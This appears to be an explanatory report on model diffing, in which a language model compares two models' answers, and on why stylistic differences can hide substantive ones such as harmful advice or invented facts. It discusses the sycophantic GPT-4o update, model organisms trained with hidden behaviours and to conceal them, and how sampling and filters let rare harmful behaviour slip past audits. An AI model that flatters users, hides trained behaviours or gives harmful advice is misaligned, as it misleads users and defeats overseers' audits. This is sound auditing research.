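# Stylistic differences hiding substantive ones when language models compare two models' outputs

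## How a language model is used to describe the difference between two models

Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two AI models, most often an older model and a newer one trained from it. The name comes from software "diff" tools, which list the lines that changed between two versions of a program. One form of model diffing uses only the models' answers. An auditor puts the same questions to both models, then has a third language model read the two sets of answers and describe in plain English how they differ. The descriptions often concern length, formatting, tone and hedging, and those differences are usually real. But the third model may leave out a change in what the new model recommends, values or refuses, or list it far down, even when that change is present in the same answers. Research on when this happens and what helps is recent and limited.

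### What fixed evaluations miss

Developers normally check a new model with fixed evaluations. Each evaluation is a set list of questions with a scoring rule, written to measure one thing, such as coding skill or readiness to help with a cyberattack. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, start from the premise that an evaluation detects only what its designers built it to detect. Many behavioural tests also reduce an answer to a single "Yes" or "No". Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, observe that two models may agree on that first word and then justify it differently.

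Human testers can also miss a substantive difference between two models when they focus on style. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations had generally looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation is that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

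Comparing two versions of a model narrows the search to what changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the analogy of a programmer who reviews an update to a million lines of code by reading only the 50 lines that changed. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* tested whether access to the second model helps. The researchers planted small changes in a model: answers about 10% longer, Python code indented by two spaces instead of four (or the reverse), and mathematical notation switched to the opposite convention. One auditing agent, a language model that writes its own test questions, could question both the changed model and the original, while a near-identical agent could question only the changed one. The agent with both models scored higher for almost every combination of planted change and triggering condition, as one would expect, since nobody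 can see that an answer is 10% too long without another answer to compare it with. All three changes affected only presentation, so the test doesn't show how much a comparison helps with a change in values. Anthropic suggests that diffing could have caught the GPT-4o problem before release, but this is conjecture, as it had not yet applied its tool to frontier models.

Anthropic's tool compares the internals of two models, and much of the literature uses "model diffing" in that sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, defines it as a search for differences in features or circuits. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next words. Output-based diffing, the subject of this report, requires only the ability to send prompts to both models, so it works on closed models and on models from different companies.

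### Propose, then verify

The basic design comes from *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022). Given two sets of texts, the method looks for a short description that is true more often of one set than of the other, such as "is longer in sentence length". The proposer, the model that writes candidate descriptions, was GPT-3. It could process only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so it was given five samples from each set. Because a description based on ten texts is a guess, Zhong and colleagues generated 60 hypotheses and had another model test each one on 400 random pairs, one text from each set, with questions of the form "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" They asked each question with the texts in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first text. The output was the five hypotheses that best distinguished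 the two sets.

Checking greatly improved the results. On 54 classification tasks that people had already described, the smaller GPT-3 alone came close to the human description on 4 (7%). Adding the checking model raised that to 17. When Zhong and colleagues also fine-tuned the proposer on examples of the job, the count rose to 33 (61%), and with the largest GPT-3 it reached 41 (76%).

### The pipeline step by step

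Kempf and colleagues apply the same two-stage idea to the answers of two language models. Their pipeline is a good example to walk through in full because its steps are simple and they describe each one.

It begins with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Each model answers each prompt once, in at most 1,024 tokens. The prompts range over many topics and aim at no behaviour in particular, which suits an auditor who does not know what to look for. The price is that a behaviour which none of the 1,000 prompts happens to provoke cannot appear in the results. (That is why Google DeepMind lets its agent write new prompts as it goes.)

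The proposer, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then receives one prompt with both answers and lists the differences, attributing each to model A or model B. Suppose someone asked how to descale a kettle, and model A replied with eight bullet points and model B with two sentences. The list might contain "Model B is more concise" and "Model A warns about fumes". A single pair of answers can't show whether either difference is a habit of the model or specific to that question. The proposer repeats this for each of the 1,000 pairs, producing a large collection of small observations.

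The pipeline finds the habits by grouping observations that mean roughly the same thing. It first replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up together. An embedding model then turns each observation into a list of numbers, placing similar meanings close to one another. The pipeline compresses each list to 128 numbers, then to 30, and uses a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN to find dense groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash condenses the observations in each group into one hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers". It is instructed to make the hypothesis specific enough to test on new answers.

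The hypothesis still doesn't identify which model it describes, because the placeholder replaced the models' names. So the pipeline looks up which model each observation originally named and uses the more common one. If 170 of a cluster's 200 observations named model B, the hypothesis becomes "Model B provides short and concise answers". If neither model accounts for at least 65% of the observations, Kempf and colleagues treat the cluster as noise and drop it.

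In the last step, a model called the judge checks each hypothesis against individual pairs of answers. It receives the hypothesis, a prompt and the two answers, and returns "Model A", "Model B" or "neither". The judge isn't told which model the hypothesis is supposed to describe, and the pipeline randomly swaps the order of the answers half the time. The pipeline first runs this check on the original 1,000 pairs and discards hypotheses that the verdicts contradict. It then runs the check on answers to 500 prompts that weren't used to write the hypotheses, and uses those verdicts to calculate the scores.

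Gemini 2.5 Flash does the extracting, summarising and judging. If it is bad at noticing a kind of difference when extracting, it may well be bad at confirming it when judging, although Kempf and colleagues did not test this. They warn that such judges can be unreliable, and that a person should check any finding with serious consequences.

### Frequency and accuracy

Two numbers summarise the verdicts. Write $J(h, t_i)$ for the judge's verdict on hypothesis $h$ and pair $t_i$. It equals 1 if the behaviour is there and the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if the judge picks the other model, and 0 if the judge answers "neither". With $n$ pairs in all, Kempf and colleagues define

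$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } J \neq 0}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } J = 1}{\text{number of pairs with } J \neq 0}.$$

Frequency measures how often the behaviour comes up. Accuracy measures how often, when it does come up, the hypothesis has named the right model. Here are invented verdicts on ten pairs for two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
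|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B gives shorter answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B recommends risky investments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hypothesis about length has eight verdicts other than zero, so its frequency is 8/10, or 80%. In seven of those eight, the verdict is model B, so its accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%. The hypothesis about investments has a frequency of 1/10, or 10%, and an accuracy of 1/1, or 100%, but that accuracy is based on a single pair of answers. The real test set, with 500 prompts, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a behaviour that comes up in 1% of the prompts has only five verdicts from which to calculate accuracy.

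Earlier work combined both quantities into one score, in effect the share of pairs with verdict 1 minus the share with verdict −1. This score equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which is 0.6 for length and 0.1 for investments in the toy set. Kempf and colleagues object that a single score loses too much information. A hypothesis that applies to a tenth of the pairs and is always right gets 0.1, and so does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

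"Frequency" here is closer to how often the two answers differ in the respect described by the hypothesis than to how often the behaviour occurs. The judge is instructed to answer "neither" when both answers fit the hypothesis equally well, so a pair in which both models push the same risky investment counts as a zero.

Pope and colleagues built a later pipeline with a stricter check. Their judge scores one answer at a time from 0 to 100 without knowing which model wrote it, and a hypothesis passes only if the two models' scores differ by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. They tried the pipeline on a model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one passing hypothesis named the persona, even though they looked only at topics other than the persona's own. This is encouraging, although they had picked personas that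 show clearly in open-ended text. Within a run, about 65% of the topics yielded a hypothesis that matched the persona. Most of the other topics also yielded a hypothesis that passed the statistical test, but it typically described a related, vaguer trait, which may be true without being the description an auditor needs.

### Hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can also propose differences, in place of a language model that reads pairs of answers. It is a small neural network that converts a language model's internal state into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from that list. Because so few of the numbers, called features, are active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as text about dogs. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run both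 models' answers through a single "reader" model, which need not be either of the models being compared, and record which features become active in which answers. A feature that is active in 30% of one model's answers and 10% of the other's is a candidate difference. A language model then turns the strongest candidates into sentences.

Kempf and colleagues run this method alongside their own and send its hypotheses to the same judge. They make one sensible change by giving the reader the prompt along with the answer. "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

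Both teams used an autoencoder from the company Goodfire that has 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521. They think the gap may exist because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". If they are right, the method is less able to describe harmful differences between models, which matter most to a safety auditor.

### Models with a known answer

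Frequency and accuracy are measured only for the hypotheses that a pipeline produces. Kempf and colleagues concede that their framework cannot assess whether true differences go undetected. Counting missed differences requires a pair of models whose differences are already known.

Researchers make such pairs by deliberately training a model to have a particular behaviour. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with biology. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares the work to mouse studies, in which scientists produce a disease in the laboratory to study it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released the largest recent set in *AuditBench*, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours among them, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to reveal these behaviours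 when asked.

Kempf and colleagues used two model organisms. One is a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which makes a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. The other is a version of Google's Gemma-2-9b fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. In both cases, the auditor's side of the comparison is the same model before fine-tuning, answering the same 1,000 WildChat prompts.

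## What separates a stylistic difference from a substantive one

Kempf and colleagues' judge prompt lists tone, structure, risk tolerance, formatting and refusal style together among its examples of behaviours that a hypothesis may describe. A single list is fine for a judge, but an auditor has to sort the behaviours, because a change in risk tolerance may be a reason to stop a release and a change in formatting usually isn't.

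A stylistic difference is a difference in how a model presents an answer, including its length, layout, tone and hedging. A substantive difference is one in what the model aims at, values, recommends, asserts or refuses. As a rough test, a difference is stylistic if it would disappear when an editor rewrote both answers in one house style while keeping every claim, recommendation and refusal. In the earlier kettle example, the editor could remove the bullet points but would have to keep the warning about fumes.

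*RealMath-Eval* (2026) applied a version of this test to a different problem, the errors that model judges make when they grade real students' maths. One possible cause was that students write less tidily than language models. The paper took 72 solutions that a judge had badly misgraded, rewrote each in a standard format with the reasoning intact, and had the judge grade them again. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them, so untidy writing explained little of the problem.

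### Disclaimers and refusals

The editor's test gives a less comfortable result for disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, although the 2022 figure comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional, such as variants of "I am an AI", and left out advice to consult a doctor.

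"I am an AI" and "see a doctor" are both strictly substantive, since the first asserts something about the speaker and the second recommends an action. But someone who has just opened a chatbot learns little from "I am an AI", and if the sentence comes with every answer, it is effectively part of the format.

Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers on high-risk medical images than on low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 34% of its answers about mammograms, and to 52% when the mammogram belonged to the category most suggestive of cancer. Losing a disclaimer that appears more often when the danger is greater is partly a substantive change, because it removes a signal of danger. The decline in disclaimers could also reflect better diagnosis, since models with higher diagnostic accuracy on images had fewer of them (a correlation of −0.64). However, accuracy and disclaimers both changed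 over the same years, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause. An auditor who finds fewer disclaimers should therefore check which answers lost them.

Differences between refusals can also be stylistic or substantive. Suppose someone asks two models how to get sleeping pills without a prescription. Both decline, but model B adds that a doctor can often see patients by video the same day. This difference is substantive, though harmless, because model B recommends something that model A doesn't. If model B had only apologised at greater length, the difference would be stylistic. If it had suggested a website that sells the pills without a prescription, it would hardly have refused at all. The hypothesis "Model B refuses in a more helpful way" could describe all three cases, even though only the second difference is stylistic.

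Researchers can also confuse the two kinds of difference. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) checked their pipeline, which Kempf and colleagues later adapted, by comparing its description of how ChatGPT's answers differ from people's with a list that human annotators had drawn up. They matched the pipeline's finding that GPT "includes disclaimers about advice limitations" to the annotators' finding that GPT refuses questions outside its knowledge, although a model can include a disclaimer and still answer the question.

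### Hedging

Hedging is the hardest case because it is both a style of writing and a claim about certainty. "This mole is probably harmless" and "This mole is harmless" make different claims, so deleting "probably" changes the substance. But people also hedge out of politeness or habit, and language models learn to do the same. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese weakened the claim, while 80% of those in Mandarin strengthened it. Both patterns match the norms of the language. Unless GPT-4o is much more certain in Mandarin than in Japanese, much of its hedging is stylistic.

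In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether each model uses a given hedge consistently. For each sentence in which a model had used a hedge such as "I think", they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the sentence, taking fewer contradictions to mean higher confidence. They then averaged the confidence over all of the model's "I think" sentences in a dataset to get the confidence it attaches to that phrase there.

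These averages carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but less well to other datasets, where the error was 0.12 to 0.29. The averages for different hedges were close together. Their order, from least to most confident, looked stable across datasets largely because Liu and Cohan had included "no hedge" as a category. When they removed it, the rank correlation for the model Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

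An auditor can learn little about how certain the new model is from a shift from "probably" to "perhaps", but may learn more when the new model drops the hedge entirely. The models in this experiment were prompted to express uncertainty when they had it, so hedges that a model adds unprompted may behave differently. Hedging also affects readers, who rely too much on confident wording whether or not the model has grounds for it. A sensible rule is to treat hedging as stylistic by default, and as substantive when dropping a hedge turns a cautious claim into a false or dangerous one.

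### Whether style and content can be separated

If style could be cleanly separated from content, an auditor could remove the style and compare what is left. The best evidence on whether this is possible comes from Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, though the models they studied date from 2024. They trained a classifier to recognise which of five chat models had written an answer, then trained it again on altered versions of the answers. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

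| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answers | 97.1% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| The formatting marks, with all text replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

The 73.1% accuracy reflects style alone, because the classifier was given the headings, bold text and bullet points but none of the answer's words. Telling the models to write differently lowered accuracy only slightly. In a separate test with four open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt limited answers to 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text.

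Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that the models also differ in meaning, and *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites their work as a sign that the differences go beyond surface statistics. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because paraphrases and translations usually keep the order of the points, the level of detail and the approximate length. A one-paragraph summary removes much of that, and accuracy drops to 58.1%. This is still almost three times the rate of guessing, so some difference in content remains, though it may lie in which topics a model covers and not in what it values. Nobody has shown how to remove style completely while keeping the content, although the reverse is possible.

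Sun and colleagues also had ChatGPT read pairs of answers and summarise how its own differed from Claude's. They present the result as an analysis of meaning, but its headings are tone, word choice, opening lines, formatting, and level of detail. Their prompt mentioned tone as something to look at, so this isn't a fair test of what a model notices unprompted. Still, an auditor who read the summary would learn nothing about what either model recommends or refuses.

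Fine-tuning tends to change a model's style along with its other behavior. When Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a base model on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma, a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. So a developer who trains a model on a few thousand answers that contain bad advice will probably also teach it the length and tone of those answers.

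Style can change even without training. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, measured style by counting 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, which linguists combine into six dimensions. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo continue texts by human writers, once with a short instruction and once with the long system prompt (the standing instructions) that OpenAI had used in ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short one. An auditor who compares two models under different system prompts may therefore find a large stylistic difference caused by the prompts rather than the models. One of the six dimensions is also the overt expression of persuasion, which many auditors would consider substantive.

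### Three ways style gets in the way

A confound is a real difference that hides the difference an auditor is looking for, or that the auditor mistakes for it. Style can be a confound in three ways, and each needs a different response.

The simplest way stylistic differences hide substantive ones is by taking up space in the list of findings. When Dunlap and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human writers, they listed their pipeline's top ten findings. Three of these ("longer, more informative", "more thorough & detailed" and "more comprehensive") matched a single finding by human annotators, that GPT gives longer and more detailed answers. The annotators also found that GPT may fabricate facts, but this was missing from the list. The repeated entries may not be the reason, as Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the proposer, itself a GPT model, is poor at noticing GPT's weaknesses.

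A stylistic difference can also look like a substantive one. The Qwen model that Kempf and colleagues studied averaged 495.8 tokens per answer before it was fine-tuned on risky financial advice and 68.1 tokens after. If, hypothetically, both versions wrote one warning per 250 tokens, the original would give about two warnings per answer and the fine-tuned version about one in every four answers. An auditor who counted warnings per answer would find a sevenfold drop, even though the rate per token was the same. Statistical adjustment for length is meant to catch this error.

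Judges are prone to the same mistake. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested four general-purpose models as judges of research ideas while varying how the ideas were presented. Presentation had a large effect on the clarity scores, which is reasonable, but it also had a large effect on the feasibility scores, even though a better description doesn't make an idea more feasible.

The results for the Qwen model may contain another example. The hypothesis that it gives "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice had a frequency of 3.4%. A hypothesis from the sparse autoencoder method, which combined potentially harmful advice with a "simplified or overly confident" presentation, had a frequency of 17.2%. Perhaps the judge counted some answers that were merely short and confident, but the second hypothesis also covers advice that "goes against common best practices", and this broader wording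 could explain the gap just as well.

Finally, a substantive difference can cause a stylistic one. A model trained to disregard risk will write less about risk, so its answers may become shorter and contain fewer caveats. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is a plausible real example. Testers noticed a change in tone, and OpenAI later concluded that their impressions "were hinting at something important". An auditor who discarded every stylistic finding would have missed this evidence.

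The description "shorter answers with fewer warnings" fits both a model that leaves out warnings to be brief and a model that disregards risk. One way to tell them apart is to ask questions that can be answered in one sentence with the warning included, such as whether to mix bleach and ammonia to clean a bath. A model that is only brief will still answer no.

### The case for reporting style

Some auditors are interested in style for its own sake. In 2024, Llama-3-70b did about as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, although it scored lower on traditional benchmarks. Dunlap and colleagues found that Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, and that users tended to prefer all three traits. The traits identified by their pipeline predicted users' choices about 61% of the time, only a little better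 than chance, and the researchers caution that something else, such as accuracy, could explain part of the preference.

Style also has practical consequences. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of its successor and found that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Nobody had documented the change, and it could break software that expects plain text. Confident wording also influences trust, so it would be wrong to treat style as noise. However, a report full of stylistic differences may leave out more serious ones. Llama's "vibes" also include "comments less on ethics" alongside humour and bold type, although it is arguably a difference in values.

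### Interestingness and abstraction

Kempf and colleagues tried to measure whether a hypothesis is worth reading. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4) rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on two scales, and the final score was their average. The raters had to assume the hypothesis was true.

Interestingness is how valuable the difference would be to a practitioner or researcher. Under the instructions, raters should reward impact, novelty, specificity, breadth and a clear next step, and penalise hypotheses that are vague, trivial or "purely stylistic (unless clearly impactful)". The exception can cover the cases above, but each rater has to decide what counts as impactful. Safety is only one of the kinds of impact listed, alongside reliability, capability, user experience and scientific understanding.

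Abstraction is how high-level the described behaviour is. Word choice and punctuation score 1 or 2, patterns within a sentence or paragraph score 3, and patterns across a whole answer or style of interaction score 4 or 5. When in doubt, raters should consider how much text they would have to read to verify the hypothesis. Length is therefore highly abstract, because raters have to see the whole answer to measure it.

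| Hypothesis (shortened) | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen is significantly shorter and more concise | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Stable Gemini prefers continuous, narrative-driven presentation | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Preview Gemini uses more pipe and hyphen characters in tables | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 4.33 | 3.33 |

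The top two rows are about style, yet both score at least 4 for abstraction. So although Kempf and colleagues report that their pipeline produces more abstract hypotheses than the sparse autoencoder method, that isn't evidence that it finds more substantive ones. They don't claim that it is, and they told the raters that abstraction is not quality.

The abstraction score also depends on wording. Under these rules, "says 'I am an AI' less often in medical answers" should get a low score because it names a specific phrase, while "is less open about its limitations" should get a high one, even though both could describe the same change.

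The interestingness score is better at marking down stylistic differences, but it doesn't measure substance either. The plain statement that the model gives harmful advice scores 2.67, while the odd remark about connecting words, which mentions the harm in passing, scores 4.33. An auditor who sorted findings by this score would therefore read the remark about connecting words first. Kempf and colleagues suggest that raters may find harmful advice more interesting when a hypothesis presents it as a shortcut or a simplified solution. Raters are also instructed to reward novelty and specificity, and "gives harmful advice" is neither very novel nor very specific.

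## Why frequent differences win at each step from sampling to filtering

A rare finding can be dropped at several points before the findings are ranked. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4%. Kempf and colleagues found it, but VibeCheck, the older system whose design they adapted, would probably have dropped it.

VibeCheck dates from October 2024 and uses GPT-4o as the proposer and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b as judges. Its hypotheses are axes along which two answers can differ, such as "Tone: Low: formal; High: friendly". Dunlap and colleagues never ran it on this Qwen model, so the calculations below apply the rules of one study to a frequency measured in another. Other judges and prompts would give a somewhat different frequency.

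### Sampling

VibeCheck's proposer reads a small random sample, by default 20 pairs of answers. If a behaviour shows up in 3.4% of pairs, the chance that none of the 20 contains it is

$$0.966^{20} \approx 0.50.$$

Half the time, then, the sample doesn't contain the behaviour, so the proposer can't find it. The behaviour has about a 35% chance of appearing in exactly one pair and a 15% chance of appearing in two or more. The length difference between the two Qwen models had a frequency of 82.6%, so it would appear in 16 or 17 of the same 20 pairs.

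A larger sample quickly reduces the chance of missing the behaviour altogether, to 25% with 40 pairs and 3% with 100. VibeCheck also repeats the search on pairs that its current axes fail to classify, which gives it more chances to find a rare difference.

### The instructions to the proposer

GPT-4o receives the sample in batches of five pairs and typically lists 5 to 10 axes per batch. Dunlap and colleagues prompt it for axes that are "easily interpretable by humans", meaning that a person could reliably say which answer is higher on the axis for any pair of texts. The requirement is reasonable, since nobody can check a vague axis, but it suits length much better than bad advice. A person can compare any two answers for length, while "recommends risky investments" doesn't apply to two recipes for lentil soup. Judging whether investment advice is reckless also takes some knowledge of investing.

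The prompt's stated aim is to understand the "overall behaviors" of the two models, which steers the proposer towards habits rather than exceptions. The prompt still allows substantive differences, and VibeCheck did report that Llama comments less on ethics than GPT-4 and Claude.

### The summary

Four batches yield perhaps 20 to 40 axes, which VibeCheck usually cuts to ten. Dunlap and colleagues describe this step as keeping the axes that appear most often. Under that rule, an axis about length that appeared in all four batches is kept ahead of an axis about reckless advice that appeared in only one batch.

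The published prompts make the effect of frequency less certain. They instruct GPT-4o to merge axes with similar meanings and, if too many remain, to reduce them to a set number of "representative" ones. They include no instruction to count. Merging might even help a rare finding, because four axes about length would become one and leave three places free. In practice the merging was incomplete, and the ChatGPT comparison still had three entries about length.

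Apart from any effect of counting, the final prompt could also lead GPT-4o to remove a substantive axis as redundant. GPT-4o has to consider whether almost all samples that score high on one axis would score high on another. Nearly all of the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers are short, so its harmful answers are presumably short too, and "disregards risk" could look redundant next to "is brief". GPT-4o is supposed to keep the more informative or more specific of two similar axes, which might preserve the substantive one.

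### The separability filter

The judges then compare the two answers in each pair on each axis. The verdict $\nu$ is 1 if model A is higher, −1 if model B is higher, and 0 if they are similar or the axis doesn't apply. Over a set $D$ of pairs, the separability score is the average verdict:

$$\text{sep}(\nu) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \nu(p).$$

The sign of the score shows only which model is higher on an axis. VibeCheck discards the axis if the score's absolute value is below 0.05.

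Apart from the sign, this is the combined score introduced earlier, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). The table applies it to four hypotheses that Kempf and colleagues report for the fine-tuned Qwen model. The first two columns of numbers are their measurements, and the last two are calculated from those.

| Hypothesis (shortened) | Frequency | Accuracy | Separability | Passes 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
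| Much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | Yes |
| Invents facts and details | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 | Yes |
| Potentially harmful advice, often presented as simple or overly confident | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.16 | Yes |
| Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | No |

The axis that states the problem most plainly fails the filter, although the judge named the right model every time. A behaviour must appear in at least 5% of pairs to pass, however reliable it is. An axis with 75% accuracy must appear in 10% of pairs, and one with 55% accuracy in 50%. Wording also matters a lot, because the broader description of harmful advice in the third row passes easily.

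A score of 0.034 is close enough to 0.05 that different judges could have changed the result. VibeCheck averages its two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so a behaviour counts even if only one judge detects it, which would raise the frequency. But it also runs each judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and records a zero for a judge whose verdict depends on the order, which would lower the frequency.

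Some cutoff is necessary because small scores can be noise, but a fixed cutoff doesn't account for how noise varies with frequency. Each half of the data on ChatGPT and human writers has 250 pairs. If an axis applies to all 250 but the models don't really differ on it, its score will still reach the 0.05 cutoff about 40% of the time. A behaviour in 3.4% of the pairs would get only eight or nine verdicts, and the chance of eight verdicts all going to the same model by luck is below 1%. A fixed cutoff therefore lets through many common axes on which the models don't differ and rejects a rare one with good evidence behind it.

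The cutoff removes axes in practice. When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama with GPT-4 and Claude on science and coding questions, only seven axes passed, although they had allowed for ten. When more than ten pass, they use a regression to select the ten that are most useful for predicting which model wrote an answer, and then sort those by separability. An axis with a verdict of 0 on 96.6% of pairs can't help predict which model wrote the answers in those pairs.

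VibeCheck also drops axes on which its two judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, is below 0.2. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two axes about safety narrowly passed, at 0.26 and 0.29, while an axis about labelled steps in mathematical answers reached 0.90. But style axes don't always score higher than substantive ones. Conciseness scored 0.37 in the comparison with human writers, below the 0.53 for an axis about comments on ethics.

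### What later pipelines changed

Kempf and colleagues removed most of these obstacles. Their proposer reads all 1,000 pairs, so it should see a behaviour with a frequency of 3.4% about 34 times. They use no separability cutoff. They do require 65% of a cluster's observations to name the same model, but this tests the direction of a difference rather than its frequency. Only the clustering still favours common differences, because it leaves out observations with too few close neighbours. These changes probably explain why their pipeline reported the harmful advice, although they also used a newer proposer.

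Pope and colleagues instead sort prompts into topics and show the proposer about 20 pairs from one topic at a time. If bad advice appears only in answers about money, it is rare overall but common within that topic, so the proposer has a fair chance of seeing it.

A behaviour that is rare within every topic would still fail Pope and colleagues' statistical test. They report the strength of each hypothesis as an AUC, the chance that a random answer from one model fits the description better than a random answer from the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a behaviour appears in 3.4% of one model's answers and never in the other's, the AUC is 0.034 + 0.966 × 0.5, or about 0.52, even with a perfect judge. In their three case studies, the weakest hypotheses that passed had AUCs of roughly 0.57 to 0.62. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline evaluates typical answers and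 may miss rare failures.

### Why VibeCheck missed the invented facts

The comparison with human annotators is the best available check on what VibeCheck leaves out. It uses a collection of questions answered both by people and by GPT-3.5. The collection's creators had 200 annotators compare both answers to 100 to 200 questions, and summarised their observations in ten points. VibeCheck missed two of these, that GPT invents facts and that it sticks to the question while people digress.

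Dunlap and colleagues attribute both omissions to the GPT proposer's failure to detect GPT's weaknesses, but small samples could explain the missing fabrications just as well. The annotators had observed that GPT fabricates "in some cases", and VibeCheck drew 40 pairs per round. If a noticeable fabrication occurred in 2% of pairs, a sample of 40 would contain none about 45% of the time.

A fabrication is also hard to recognise when it is present. Anyone can see that one answer is longer, but an invented citation looks like a real one to a reader with nothing to check it against. A proposer from any company would have this problem.

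The judges might have rejected the finding even if GPT-4o had proposed it. In one published example, the question was which way the parabola $x = ay^2$ opens when $a$ is negative. Llama answered "down" and GPT correctly answered "left", but GPT-4o-mini judged Llama's answer more technically accurate. A filter that relies on such judgments will have trouble with any axis about accuracy.

The second miss may be partly due to how matches were counted. VibeCheck's full list for this comparison includes an axis that runs from "Focuses strictly on the topic" to "Provides additional irrelevant context and discussion", which is close to the annotators' observation about digression.

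Later results show that a proposer can report fabrication when it is common. Kempf and colleagues found it in both of their fine-tuned models, with frequencies of 39.1% for Qwen and 26.5% for Gemma. Their proposer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported this weakness in Gemma even though the same company makes both models. These results fit the view that frequency was the problem in the ChatGPT comparison, but they don't prove it, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is also newer than GPT-4o.

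### Two versions of Gemini

Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google itself released, a less artificial case than a model fine-tuned on bad advice. Nearly all the differences they report are about presentation. The preview version uses more headings, lists, tables and mathematical notation, while the stable version writes in a more continuous, conversational way.

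A search of the answers for the relevant symbols confirmed the increase in tables. It also showed that the share of answers with equations in LaTeX, a code for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. So the proposer hadn't invented the changes in formatting. The sparse autoencoder method, which doesn't rely on a language model's judgment to pick its candidates, also returned mostly formatting differences. Of the two methods, only this one explicitly named the increase in mathematical notation.

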